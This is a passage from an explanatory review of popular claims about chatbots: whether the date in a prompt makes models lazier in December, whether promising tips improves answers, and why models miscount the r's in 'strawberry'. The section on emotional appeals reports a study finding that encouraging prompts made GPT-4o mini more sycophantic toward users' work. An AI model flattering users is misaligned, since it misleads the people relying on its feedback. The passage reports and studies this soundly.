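To look for seasonal patterns in the multiple-choice results, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated the correlation between date and accuracy for each of 27 combinations of model and dataset. A correlation of −1 means accuracy falls steadily through the year, and 1 means it rises steadily. The values ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, with a median of 0.02. The researchers also checked whether different models did better on the same dates. Two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. The researchers concluded that the date acts as noise specific to each model and dataset.

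That is good evidence against a steady decline over the year, or against all models sharing the same good and bad dates. It is much weaker evidence against a dip in December alone, because December has only 31 of the 366 dates. Even if a model scored lower on every December date than on any other date, and its scores otherwise varied at random, the correlation would be only −0.23, well within the range the researchers found. A smaller dip, of one standard deviation of the daily scores, would give about −0.13.

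The winter version would be even harder to detect this way. If scores fell by one standard deviation in January, February and December, the low values at both ends of the year would largely cancel. The correlation would be about +0.1, as if the model had improved slightly.

The comparison between models isn't sensitive to a short dip either. If two models shared a December dip of one standard deviation and otherwise had nothing in common, they would agree on about 52% of dates instead of 50%. If both scored below average on every day in December, agreement would reach only about 54%. The observed 51% therefore doesn't rule out a shared dip of one standard deviation.

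This study makes a large December dip shared by most models less likely, because such a dip would have pulled the median correlation clearly below zero, and the median was slightly above it. The researchers also plotted accuracy by date for every model and saw no obvious pattern, though a month of unusually low scores should stand out. They could have missed a small dip, or one in only a few models. They could use their data to test for a dip directly by comparing the average for December with the averages for the other months.

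Such a comparison would still measure accuracy. The answer in the multiple-choice tests is a single letter, so it can't get shorter. The models wrote at length in the mathematics, programming and translation tasks, but the researchers didn't report the length of those answers or look for a yearly trend in it.

They also ran GPT-5.1, one of OpenAI's commercial models, from 3 to 9 December 2025. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best day and the worst, or about eight questions. The results show that a commercial model can be sensitive to the date, but they can't show whether December is worse because the test covered no other month.

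### Which answers change, and in which months

In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined answers to individual questions, not just total scores. They tested six open models on 96 questions from each of four benchmarks and had the software always pick the most likely token, so that repeated runs gave identical text. They compared nine dates from 2024 to 2026 and counted "item flips", questions whose answers changed between right and wrong.

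Changing the date typically flipped 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, or about six out of 96 questions. This was the median across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the highest was 23.7%. Total accuracy typically changed by only 2.3 percentage points, because the answers that became right partly offset those that became wrong. For example, Llama-3.2-3B was asked to solve *x*² + 1 = 0 in a number system where 1 + 1 equals 0. It found no solutions when the date was 10 February 2025, but correctly found *x* = 1 when the date was 12 February.

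Moving the date by one day flipped the results on 4.3% of the questions. Keeping the date fixed and changing how many prompts the computer processed at once flipped 4.2%. A difference in results between May and December is therefore weak evidence by itself that the month matters. Researchers should compare it with the differences between other pairs of dates, and with those produced by changes unrelated to the calendar.

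Final answers to the same question under two dates also differed in length, by an average of 5% for Mistral's model, 27% for SmolLM3, and between 11% and 17% for the other four models. These figures aren't comparable to Lynch's 5%, because Zahran and colleagues averaged the size of each difference regardless of direction, while Lynch took the difference between two averages. If half of the answers became 10% longer and the other half 10% shorter, Zahran and colleagues' measure would be 10% even though the average length hadn't changed. By that measure, two of Lynch's May answers would typically differ by about 17%, assuming a standard deviation of 633 characters and a roughly normal curve.

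The part of the study closest to the December theory is a ranking of all 1,096 real dates from 2024 to 2026. For each date, the researchers measured how far the model's token probabilities moved from those under a reference date in June or July 2026. The results differed from model to model:

- For the two Llama models, the month mattered most. January dates moved the output of Llama-3.2-3B five times as much as its median date did, and December dates about twice as much.
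- For Mistral's model and gpt-oss, the year mattered more than the month.
- For SmolLM3, no part of the date stood out from the numerical noise.

Researchers singled out 48 dates that changed the Llama models' output most, and 40 of them were in the middle of December or January. The text for those dates was different but not necessarily shorter or worse, so the result doesn't show that the models write less in winter.

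The reference date also makes the pattern hard to interpret. It was 14 July for both Llama models, and January is the month farthest from July. If text differs more when the dates are further apart in the year, that alone would make January's text differ most. The Llama models' standard prompt also gives December 2023 as their knowledge cutoff, which may interact with dates near that month. Zahran and colleagues note that they can't separate these explanations without a second reference date.

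They did check whether the dates that changed the output most also lowered accuracy. On MMLU, the worst of those dates for Llama-3.2-3B was 15 December 2024. Eight answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, a loss of 6.2 points, but the p-value was 0.11, and this was the worst of six dates chosen because they were likely to have an effect. For this model, the six dates lowered accuracy more on average than random dates on two of the four benchmarks. This is the closest either study came to finding a winter effect, and it comes from one small model. Across all the models, no date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss.

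The same study also gives a reason to doubt plausible explanations of a date's effect. The researchers searched dates from the year 0 to 9999 for those that changed the output most. Given the date 17 January 3846, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.5 points lower on MMLU, largely because it refused to answer. One refusal cited the model's knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and the current year, 3846. But the year alone did not cause the refusals, since with the date 14 July 3846 the model refused hardly anything and scored 1 point higher than with the reference date.

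### Why the 2023 claim remains open

Neither study tested GPT-4 Turbo, and neither reports average answer length month by month. They show that a date can change a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the question, but not that December makes the answers shorter.

It is also hard to predict whether a model receives the current date. Llama 3.1's standard prompt gives the date as 26 July 2024 every day unless the surrounding software supplies another one, so the date can't make a model with that default write less in December. Other models receive the real date without the user's knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent Qwen3 a question through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. The model correctly gave the date as 10 July 2026, so the provider must have added it. Anyone who repeated Lynch's test through such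 a service could send the model two dates, the one in the experiment and the real one.

An exact repeat would need the same GPT-4 Turbo snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, tested with Lynch's request and several similar ones for all twelve months. OpenAI may no longer let developers run that snapshot, and it has not released it for others to run on their own computers. A test on a current model could show whether that model writes less in December, but not whether GPT-4 Turbo did in 2023.

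## Does promising a tip get better answers?

The tipping theory began as a joke. On 28 November 2023, while users were complaining about lazy answers, the programmer Theia Vogel posted on X about tipping ChatGPT, and someone asked whether a tip would help. She tried it and posted the result on 1 December. She had asked for the code of a simple convnet, a type of neural network often used on images, in PyTorch, a programming library, and added a sentence saying she would not tip, would tip $20 for a perfect solution, or would tip $200.

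Vogel averaged the length of five answers for each version. Compared with the plain request, the answers were 2% shorter when she refused to tip, 6% longer when she offered $20 and 11% longer when she offered $200, according to Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses*. She attributed the extra length to more detail, Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* reported. ChatGPT didn't mention the tip until she did, and then it declined the money. With only five answers for each version, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

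Length was also the only thing she measured. A promise of money could also make the model follow instructions more closely (compliance), get the right answer more often (accuracy), or write something a reader would find better (quality). These don't have to change together. Somebody who asks for a simple program may be worse off with one that is 11% longer.

### How longer answers became better answers

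Windows Central called Vogel's test a study and promised accuracy as well as detail in its headline, although she had not reported checking whether the code worked. Search Engine Journal described the test as unscientific but still called the 6% increase an "improvement in output length".

An academic paper soon supported the claim. In *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4*, Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) gave 26 pieces of advice for writing prompts. The sixth was to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" They tested each piece of advice on 20 questions, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several sizes of Meta's Llama. For each question, human raters compared one answer to the original prompt with one answer to a rewritten prompt. Search Engine Journal reported a 45% improvement from tipping, a figure it took from one of the paper's charts.

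The 45% figure is probably the share of questions that got a better answer, not the amount by which the answers improved. Bsharat and colleagues define the score as the percentage increase in quality, but they explain the highest score by saying that the advice improved every question they applied it to. If so, 45% is 9 questions out of 20, and the 5% that Search Engine Journal gives for leaving out "please" and "thank you" is one question.

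The answer with the tip could also have won nine times out of 20 if the tip had no effect. Two answers to the same prompt differ because of sampling, and a rater will often prefer one. If the tip did nothing and the raters had to pick a winner every time, the answer with the tip would win about 10 times out of 20. If they could declare a tie, it would win less often, but still sometimes. The researchers could have measured this by having the raters compare two answers to the original prompt, but they describe no such comparison. They also don't say whether the raters knew which answer came from which prompt.

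Some of the rewritten prompts changed more than one thing. The example that opens the paper combines a tip with a request for a simple explanation, so a better answer could have come from either. Another example is meant to show the effect of asking for an unbiased answer, but the new prompt also asks for "differing viewpoints" on climate change, which the original didn't.

Promising a tip doesn't stand out among the other advice either. Bsharat and colleagues found gains from all 26 pieces of advice, averaging around 50%. Because everything they tested appeared to help, the results are weak evidence for any one item. They acknowledge that they used a limited selection of questions and that other raters might have judged the answers differently.

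### Tests with right and wrong answers

Gauthier had already tried offering a tip to reduce unfinished code, which users were complaining about. In his benchmark for lazy coding, a program checks the result, so an answer gets no credit for being longer or friendlier. He added a prompt claiming that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and suffered from "truncated code trauma". In results Aider published in December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo scored lower with this prompt than without it in both edit formats.

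Gauthier doesn't say how far the scores fell, and with 89 tasks a drop of a few points could be chance. The prompt also combined the tip with three other appeals, so the result can't show that the tip did any harm. It does make a large benefit from the tip unlikely, unless the other appeals cancelled it out.

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that tested the tip separately. The researchers tested ChatGPT (the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) and three sizes of Llama 2 on 11 tasks with known answers, such as detecting sarcasm, judging grammar and solving school mathematics problems. They collected 11,000 answers for each version of the prompt, with the temperature set to 0 so that the models always picked the most likely token. One version had no extra sentence, and others used tip sentences inspired by Vogel's post.

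| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 tip | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |
| "Thank you." | 43.1% | 56.5% | 64.4% | 78.0% |
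| Question reworded as a command | 49.4% | 54.4% | 64.3% | 78.3% |

Promising a tip raised the smallest model's accuracy by up to 10.8 percentage points and lowered the largest Llama model's by up to 8.1. Given the number of answers, neither change is likely to be due to chance. ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed, though it was slightly lower with every promise than with none.

The results also don't support the theory that a model works harder for more money. Offering $1,000 did worse than offering $1 in all four models, though by only 0.1 points in ChatGPT. Vogel had found the opposite for answer length, where $200 had a larger effect than $20.

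Even the smallest model's gain may have little to do with money. Its accuracy rose by 7.6 points when Salinas and Morstatter reworded the question as a command, without promising a tip. A placebo prompt adds a sentence of similar length with no relevant meaning, to show the effect of any change in wording. "Thank you" is close to a placebo, and for ChatGPT it gave the same accuracy as refusing to tip and almost the same accuracy as promising a tip.

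Salinas and Morstatter also mapped the versions of the prompt, placing two close together if they led to right and wrong answers on the same questions. For ChatGPT, the refusal to tip was in the same cluster as the promises. A reward and the lack of one should have opposite effects, so this looks more like a response to the topic of tipping than to an incentive. The amount still made some difference, because larger tips were farther from the refusal on the map.

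Salinas and Morstatter compared their results with those of Bsharat and colleagues and concluded that a tip had a much smaller effect than the earlier paper had suggested, except in the smallest model. But the tests measure different things. Salinas and Morstatter mostly asked for a label from a fixed list, and a promise of money can't make a one-word label more detailed or better written.

### Can a tip make a model follow instructions?

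In February 2024, a programmer tested whether incentives made GPT-3.5 follow instructions better by asking it for stories of exactly 200 characters, a length that is easy to check but hard for a language model to hit. The programmer collected 100 stories with no incentive and 100 for each of several promises, including tips of $500 and $1,000, a bonus of $100,000, concert tickets and world peace. Other prompts included threats of fines, illness or death.

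The stories for $500 and $100,000 missed the target by less than those with no incentive, but the stories for $1,000 were longer on average. A bigger reward wouldn't explain that pattern. A single very long story could also decide which promise looked best, because the measure squared each story's distance from 200 characters before averaging. One story of 1,200 characters added as much to the total as 100 stories that each missed by 100.

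For most of the promises and threats, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test showed no significant difference between the distributions of story lengths with and without the incentive. The test measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of stories that fall below any given length. With 100 stories in each set, that gap must be about 19 percentage points to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

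The programmer then combined promises with threats in 100 different ways, with 30 stories for each. In a later test of quality, GPT-4 wrote one news article for each combination and rated whether it was good enough to print without edits. The ratings showed no pattern. The best article came from promising to make the model's mother proud and threatening to fire it, two incentives that had done badly in the test of length. One of the other top articles came from a prompt with no incentive. The programmer reasonably called the results inconclusive, because one article per combination is too few to separate the effect of an incentive from chance, and with so many combinations some will score well by chance.

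### A 50-cent bonus for 23 models

The most extensive test of a promised payment comes from economics. Economists often measure how hard people work by paying them to do small, tedious tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) examined whether participants in online experiments could hand these tasks to a chatbot, and whether a chatbot would respond to pay as people do.

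Belotti and colleagues tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between February 2025 and March 2026, on eight tasks. The models had to add, count, decode letters, find two numbers that add up to 10, continue a sequence, solve a small Sudoku, read distorted text and copy a string of symbols. Each model did each task 20 times with each of five prompts, and only an exactly correct answer counted. The researchers registered their plan publicly and published their code and data.

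All five prompts told the model to solve the task as accurately as possible. They differed in two ways:

| What the prompt said about money | What it said about the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 68.5% |
| No payment or bonus | Nothing | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | Nothing | 68.6% |
| No payment or bonus | It is a human participant | 68.6% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | It is a human participant | 68.6% |

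The second and third prompts make the best comparison because both mention money, so the mention alone can't explain a difference between them. The promise raised accuracy by half a percentage point, or about 18 of the 3,680 answers (23 × 8 × 20) collected for each prompt. When the model was told that it was a human participant, the promise made no difference.

On tasks like these, a promise of $0.50 may help or hurt a little on average, but the results rule out an improvement of 5 or 10 points. Belotti and colleagues estimated the differences with a statistical model that accounts for task difficulty and chatbot strength. Converted into percentage points, the difference between the second and third prompts has a standard error of about 0.8, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +2 points.

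Some p-values in the published tables are wrong. They include 1.04 and 1.08, but a p-value is a probability and can't exceed 1. The p-value listed for the comparison between the second and third prompts is 1.07. The difference between those prompts is 0.63 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.53, or about 0.97 after correcting for comparing every pair of prompts. The error doesn't affect the percentages, and readers can work out from the other numbers in the tables that none of the differences is close to significant.

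The average could still hide opposite effects on different models, so the researchers calculated the effect of the promise separately for each model on each task. Most of the differences were no larger than 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and the same model's score often rose on one task and fell on another. That looks like chance, but 20 answers are too few to rule out an effect on any particular model. For a model that gets half of its answers right, the standard error of such a difference is about 16 percentage points.

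The tasks also left limited room for improvement. With the plain prompt, the models got 100% of the additions right and at least 90% on three other tasks. Most of the possible gains were in the remaining four, where accuracy ranged from 25% for Sudoku to 77% for distorted text. If a promise helped only on those four, a gain of 4 points on each would raise the overall average by 2 points, which is about the most the confidence interval allows.

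The experiment doesn't settle Vogel's claim, because it measured the accuracy of answers, not their length. Each task had one correct answer in a prescribed format, whereas a request for a program can be answered at many lengths. A tip might matter only when the prompt leaves the length open. The bonus was also small, at $0.50 an answer compared with Vogel's $200, although Salinas and Morstatter's results don't suggest that a larger sum would have more effect.

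### Does a model always make the same effort?

Belotti and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a language model can't vary its effort, which is always at its maximum, because each query triggers a "fixed computational process" that the wording of the prompt doesn't alter.

This is roughly right for a single token, because a model does about the same amount of computation to produce each one, whatever the prompt promises. But the prompt affects how many tokens the model writes, and writing more can improve the result. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 did worse on questions about prime numbers once it stopped writing out its steps.

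The explanation assumes that a model's effort is fixed, which fits reasoning models especially poorly. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of the chain varies from one question to the next. Some also have an adjustable reasoning effort, which Belotti and colleagues set to "high".

A promise of money could in principle work by making a model reason for longer, but the experiment could easily have missed this effect. The researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong. A model that responded to the bonus by rechecking its Sudoku solution could run out of tokens and be marked wrong. They recorded how many tokens each answer used, but don't compare the numbers with and without the bonus. The accuracy results are good evidence that the bonus didn't help under these conditions,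 but they aren't evidence that it had no effect on how the models worked.

They recommend that economists give participants similar tasks with and without pay, since a participant who responds to the money is more likely to be human. That would work only if the chatbot ignored money on the task used in the experiment, and results from eight tasks can't establish that for all the others.

### A promised $1,000 and the length of answers

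Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, did compare lengths. They wrote 1,305 varied tasks, from coding and summarising to writing stories, and put a sentence in front of each one. The sentence about money read "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward". They asked the models how motivated they were to do the task, on a scale from 1 to 100. In a separate session they had the models do it, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 7 on seven points, including accuracy, completeness and attention to detail. Here are the averages without and with the promise:

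| Model | Reported motivation | Grade | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 → 92 | 5.77 → 5.48 | 512 → 461 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81 → 89 | 5.65 → 5.56 | 504 → 501 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 → 69 | 5.28 → 5.00 | 527 → 455 |
| Mistral 7B | 81 → 85 | 5.11 → 5.01 | 452 → 440 |

The promise raised self-reported motivation for all four models and lowered all four grades. The answers also got shorter, by 10% for GPT-4o and 14% for Llama, though the change for GPT-4o mini was too small to distinguish from chance. Vogel had found the opposite, but she tested a single request, and this test used many more. The shorter answers rule out a general rule that promising money makes chatbots write more. Vogel's result may still not have been an accident, because she used a different model and put the promise at the end of the prompt.

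The lower grades are harder to interpret, because the comparison was with a prompt that had no extra sentence. Nahum and colleagues tried ten sentences, including encouragement, guilt and punishment, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama each got a lower average grade with all ten. Perhaps any irrelevant sentence at the start of a task makes the answer slightly worse. A placebo prompt would have shown how much of the drop was due to the money. For GPT-4o, at least, the promise of $1,000 lowered the grade more than encouragement did, so the wording must matter too.

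Another of the ten sentences threatened the model with losing money. GPT-4o's answers were 17% longer, but their average grade was 5.64, still below the 5.77 for the plain task. Judged by length alone, the threat would seem to have worked. Nahum and colleagues write that the threat of losing money consistently increased the number of tokens, but in their own table Llama's answers shrank from 527 tokens to 484.

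Another weakness is that GPT-4o alone graded the answers, including its own. The differences are also small. GPT-4o's loss of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale is clear in an average over more than a thousand tasks, but a user would be unlikely to notice it in a single answer.

### Emotional appeals without money

People often combine tips with emotional appeals, as Gauthier's prompt did. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested emotional appeals without tips by adding sentences expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. The largest gain came from encouragement written by people, which raised accuracy from 91% to 93%. Anger lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

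These changes are smaller than the variation in the baseline. The questions without an emotional sentence scored from 89% to 93%, depending on which set of prompts the researchers compared them with. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that the small differences may mean nothing. They also used the same model to write most of the emotional sentences, answer the questions and judge the answers.

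They report a clearer effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an emotional sentence, and then had it pick the more positive of the two responses. If the sentence made no difference, the model should pick the response to the emotional prompt half the time. It did so between 61% and 73% of the time when the model itself had written the encouragement, but 53%, 48% and 39% of the time when people had written it. The conclusion that positive emotion makes the model more agreeable therefore depends on who wrote the prompt. A positive response is also not necessarily sycophantic, because some poems deserve praise.

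Still, the result suggests one way users could come to believe in such prompts. If a sentence makes the feedback warmer without making the answers more accurate, people who judge by their impression may well think it has improved the answers.

### Does the link between reward and effort carry over?

The theory was that tips work because models learn from human writing, in which people work harder for a reward. This seems to be partly true. Nahum and colleagues also gave five models pairs of tasks, attached the $1,000 reward to one task in each pair, and told the models to choose one and do it. The models chose the rewarded task 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% when there was no reward. Mistral's model chose it 95% of the time.

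The models have evidently learned to associate rewards with more attractive tasks, and this affects how they rate their motivation and choose what to do. They could have learned the association from the many texts in which people prefer paid work to unpaid work. It does not necessarily help them do the work better, because a model can imitate a motivated worker's words without being able to find the right numbers for a Sudoku.

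When Nahum and colleagues promised models money for doing the same task, the models reported more motivation, but the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Mistral got slightly worse. The researchers conclude that raising motivation is not enough to improve performance consistently. They emphasise that reported motivation and performance are correlated, at between 0.33 and 0.41, but those correlations compare different tasks. The models reported little motivation for tasks they couldn't do, such as those that need a body, and more for tasks they do well, such as coding.

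## Why would tokens make a chatbot miscount letters?

In the summer of 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT often counted only two r's in "strawberry", which has three. The question spread across social media and technology forums around the middle of that year, according to Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly*. Anyone could reproduce the mistake in seconds and see that the answer was wrong, which was not true of complaints about laziness.

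In *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (10 August 2024), Legoktm discussed one of these conversations and got the same wrong answer from GPT-4o. In the conversation, ChatGPT answered "two" and repeated it when the user asked whether it was sure. The user then told it to count "straw" and "berry" separately. It counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", and added them to get three, but still said the whole word had only two.

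By the end of the month the joke had reached the press. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected posts from 26 and 27 August, along with articles in TechCrunch and Inc. In one post, the author John Scalzi complained that a chatbot would accept the correction and then give the wrong answer again in the same conversation. OpenAI was reportedly working on a project called Strawberry, which helped the joke.

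The standard explanation was circulating before the strawberry question. On 20 February 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just left OpenAI, published a two-hour video lecture on tokenizers. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written version of the lecture, attributes much of the odd behaviour of language models to tokenization. Willison (2024) recommended the closing part of the lecture, which covers the models' trouble with reversing strings and doing arithmetic. A commenter on *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls worrying in 2019 about how tokens affected GPT-2's poetry. When the strawberry question came along, Analytics India Magazine wrote, "It is not Hallucination; it is Tokenisation". Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, cite Karpathy for both the question and the explanation, which they call the "top-voted conjecture"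 among researchers.

People had proposed the letter theory before the famous mistake, so it was more credible at the outset than the December theory. Whether tokens cause the mistake depends on what happens to a word inside the model.

### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. As leerob describes it in *Tokens & Embeddings / Tokenization*, the process starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text (an English letter takes up one byte). A program finds the most common pair of neighbouring bytes in a large body of text and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this, treating each new token as a single unit, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

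Suppose, as an invented example, that the text contains "raw" five times, "straw" three times, "law" twice and "step" once. The program makes these merges:

1. The letters a and w are neighbours 10 times, more than any other pair, so "aw" becomes a token.
2. The letter r comes before "aw" 8 times, which produces "raw".
3. The letters s and t are neighbours 4 times, which produces "st".
4. "st" comes before "raw" 3 times, which produces "straw".

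A tokenizer that stopped after three merges would split "straw" into "st" and "raw", while one that made the fourth merge would have a single token for the word. If the text had also contained "string" a dozen times, the program would have built "st" and then "str" first, and "straw" would have been split into "str" and "aw" until a later merge joined them. The split depends on how often letter sequences occur in the whole text, so it needn't match syllables or meaningful parts of a word.

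### What the model receives for "strawberry"

Published accounts disagree on how "strawberry" is split into tokens. Spicker first gave the split as "straw" and "berry" in *strawberry tokenisation*, then corrected it in December 2025 to "str", "aw" and "berry", the split in GPT-4's tokenizer. Legoktm gives the same three tokens, with the IDs 496, 675 and 15717. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) gives "st", "raw" and "berry" for GPT-4o.

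All of these apply to the word with nothing in front of it. In a sentence, a space normally comes before the word, and tokenizers usually attach that space to the word. Willison found that GPT-2's tokenizer has separate tokens for many words with the space included, so ordinary sentences need fewer tokens. According to *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, GPT-4o receives the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" as eight numbers, one of which, 101830, stands for the whole word "strawberry" and the space before it.

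| Text | Model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| strawberry, with nothing before it | GPT-4 | str · aw · berry |
| strawberry, with nothing before it | GPT-4o | st · raw · berry |
| strawberry, after a space | GPT-4o | One token |
| STRAWBERRY, after a space | GPT-4o | Four tokens |
| strawberry, after an opening bracket | GPT-4 | (str · aw · berry |

The popular claim that the word splits into three fragments is therefore wrong for GPT-4o when a user types the question as an ordinary sentence. Anyone can check a split with tiktoken, OpenAI's free tokenizer. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* includes code that compares several tokenizers on the same text. The check is useful only if the text includes the spaces and punctuation of the real prompt.

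### Why the letters are missing from the vector

The model next uses each token's number to look up a row in a table called the embedding table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers, and all later calculations use these vectors. Karpathy's small teaching model has only 65 tokens, one for each distinct character in its training text. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) trained models with GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Each row in their largest model has 1,536 numbers, so the table holds about 154 million numbers.

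The rows start out as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them so that the model predicts text better. The software never computes the row for "berry" from the letters b, e, r, r and y. The number 15717 is only a label, and the rows for "berry" and "Berry" start out as unrelated as the rows for "berry" and "Tuesday". In Karpathy's small model, by contrast, every r in the input has the same number and the same row, so the three r's in "strawberry" would enter the calculation as three copies of one vector.

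FastML's *How many letters R are there in the word STRAWBERRY?* compares the chatbot's task to counting the e's in "77". The digits contain no letters, so the question makes sense only after someone writes them out as "seventy-seven", which has four e's.

Rabe and colleagues propose giving the model each token's spelling, which it normally doesn't receive, along with the token. They give each of the 256 byte values its own vector, add up the vectors for a token's first 16 bytes, and average the sum with the token's usual row. In their tests this helped a small model count letters, though it still got most of the answers wrong.

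### How a model can learn to spell anyway

FastML also claims that language models can't expand "77" into words. But a person who sees "77" can count its e's because they remember how it is spelled, and a model may also have learned spellings that its input leaves out. A commenter on the LessWrong post compares the model to somebody who hears the word "strawberry" and can spell it and count the r's without seeing any letters.

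The text that models learn from contains a good deal of information about spelling. Sometimes people write a word out letter by letter, with spaces or hyphens, and each letter is then usually a token. Commenters also point to less obvious clues:

- Models learn to rewrite text in capitals, which links the single token for "strawberry" to the four tokens for "STRAWBERRY".
- Models learn that "strawbery" is a misspelling of "strawberry", although the two consist of different tokens.
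- A line of computer code might check whether the part of "strawberry" after the w is the same as the part of "raspberry" after the p. A model that learns to predict such code has learned something about the letters in both words, even if it never meets either word spelled out.

Learning this way takes more data, as Rabe and colleagues point out. GPT-4's vocabulary contains 11 versions of "apple" that differ in capitals and in what comes before the word, and the model must learn the spelling of each. Rare tokens appear in fewer texts that could teach the model their spelling. The LessWrong post's example is "riedenheit", a fragment of German words that is a single token for GPT-4o. ChatGPT misspelled it when the post's author asked how to spell it, but spelled it correctly when asked whether it could do so "letter-by-letter". The model must have had the information in some form, and the wording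 of the question affected whether the model used it.

That post originally said that GPT-4o could answer the strawberry question only by memorising that token 101830 contains three r's, but its author later withdrew this as too strong. A model could instead remember the word's spelling and count the r's from that. The author still maintains that a model can't count characters in its input, because the input contains none.

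### Where the count could go wrong

A model that receives "strawberry" as one token and counts the r's has four things to do:

1. Recover the letters s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r and y.
2. Find the letters that match r.
3. Keep a running total, which goes from 1 to 2 to 3.
4. Report the total.

Tokens make only the first step, recovering the letters, harder. If a model can do that but still answers "two", the cause must be in a later step, and researchers and users have suggested several possibilities.

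One explanation is that models are bad at counting. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model may identify the letters in each token but fail to add them up across the word. Xu and Ma summarise a theoretical argument by Yehudai and colleagues that the length of a model's vectors limits how well it can count, and that words with more different letters are harder. But Fu and colleagues note that the vectors in many current models are longer than the argument requires, so this limit probably doesn't explain why models miscount the letters in "strawberry".

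Another suggestion, from Fu and colleagues, is that a model may tend to answer 0 or 1 whatever the word, because most letters occur in a given word once or not at all. This can't fully explain "strawberry", where the usual wrong answer was 2. A commenter on Language Log had an idea that fits better. People who ask about the r's in "strawberry" usually want to know whether the end of the word has one r or two, so "two" is the helpful answer. If human writing contains that exchange often enough, a model could have learned the answer without counting. However, another commenter reported that a chatbot got "raspberry" right, which also has three r's and ends in "berry". One answer is weak evidence, but an explanation that relies on the ending should apply to both words.

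The model may also be able to do every step, but not all of them at once. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of processing stages, called layers, to produce each token. A step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer. If the model begins its answer with "There are two", it has to recover the letters, find the matches and add them up before it writes "two". If it first writes the letters down with a running total, it can read each result back from its own text. A commenter on the LessWrong post had GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, write one letter of "strawberry" per line and keep count of the r's, and it got three.

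The conversation about "straw" and "berry" seems to support this last explanation, since ChatGPT counted the r's in both halves correctly and added the counts. It is also evidence against the idea that the model had failed to learn that "berry" contains a double r. But the token theory could still explain the result. In the user's question, "straw" and "berry" each followed a space, so ChatGPT received different tokens from the one for the whole word. It might have learned to spell the short words well but "strawberry" badly.

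### What each explanation predicts

Single conversations can't separate these explanations, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when somebody changes the task:

| Change to the task | Tokens hide the letters | Models count badly | Models favour common answers | Models answer without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put spaces between the letters | Errors mostly disappear | Errors remain | Errors remain | Errors remain in direct answers |
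| Ask about a letter that occurs several times | Little change, unless the repeats share a token | More errors with every repeat | Answers are too low | More errors in direct answers only |
| Choose words with more letters in each token | More errors | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Use a model that reads characters | Errors mostly disappear | Errors remain | Errors remain | Errors remain in direct answers |
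| Count the words in a list | Few errors | Errors remain | Answers drift towards common totals | Errors remain in direct answers |

Putting spaces between the letters looks like the most direct test, because each letter then gets its own token. FastML recommends this as a way to give the model "a fair chance". The tester must insert the spaces, because a model asked to spell the word before counting gets separate letters but also does part of the work in writing. If its answers improve, either the token explanation or the one about written steps could account for the improvement.

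A failure to improve wouldn't fully rule out tokens as the cause either. A commenter on the LessWrong post compares a model that suddenly receives single letters to a person born blind who doesn't see normally straight after surgery restores their sight. A model trained on larger chunks may have had too little practice with letters. Xu and Ma treat this lack of practice as a separate explanation, which predicts that the model should do badly at any task whose text arrives letter by letter, including tasks without counting.

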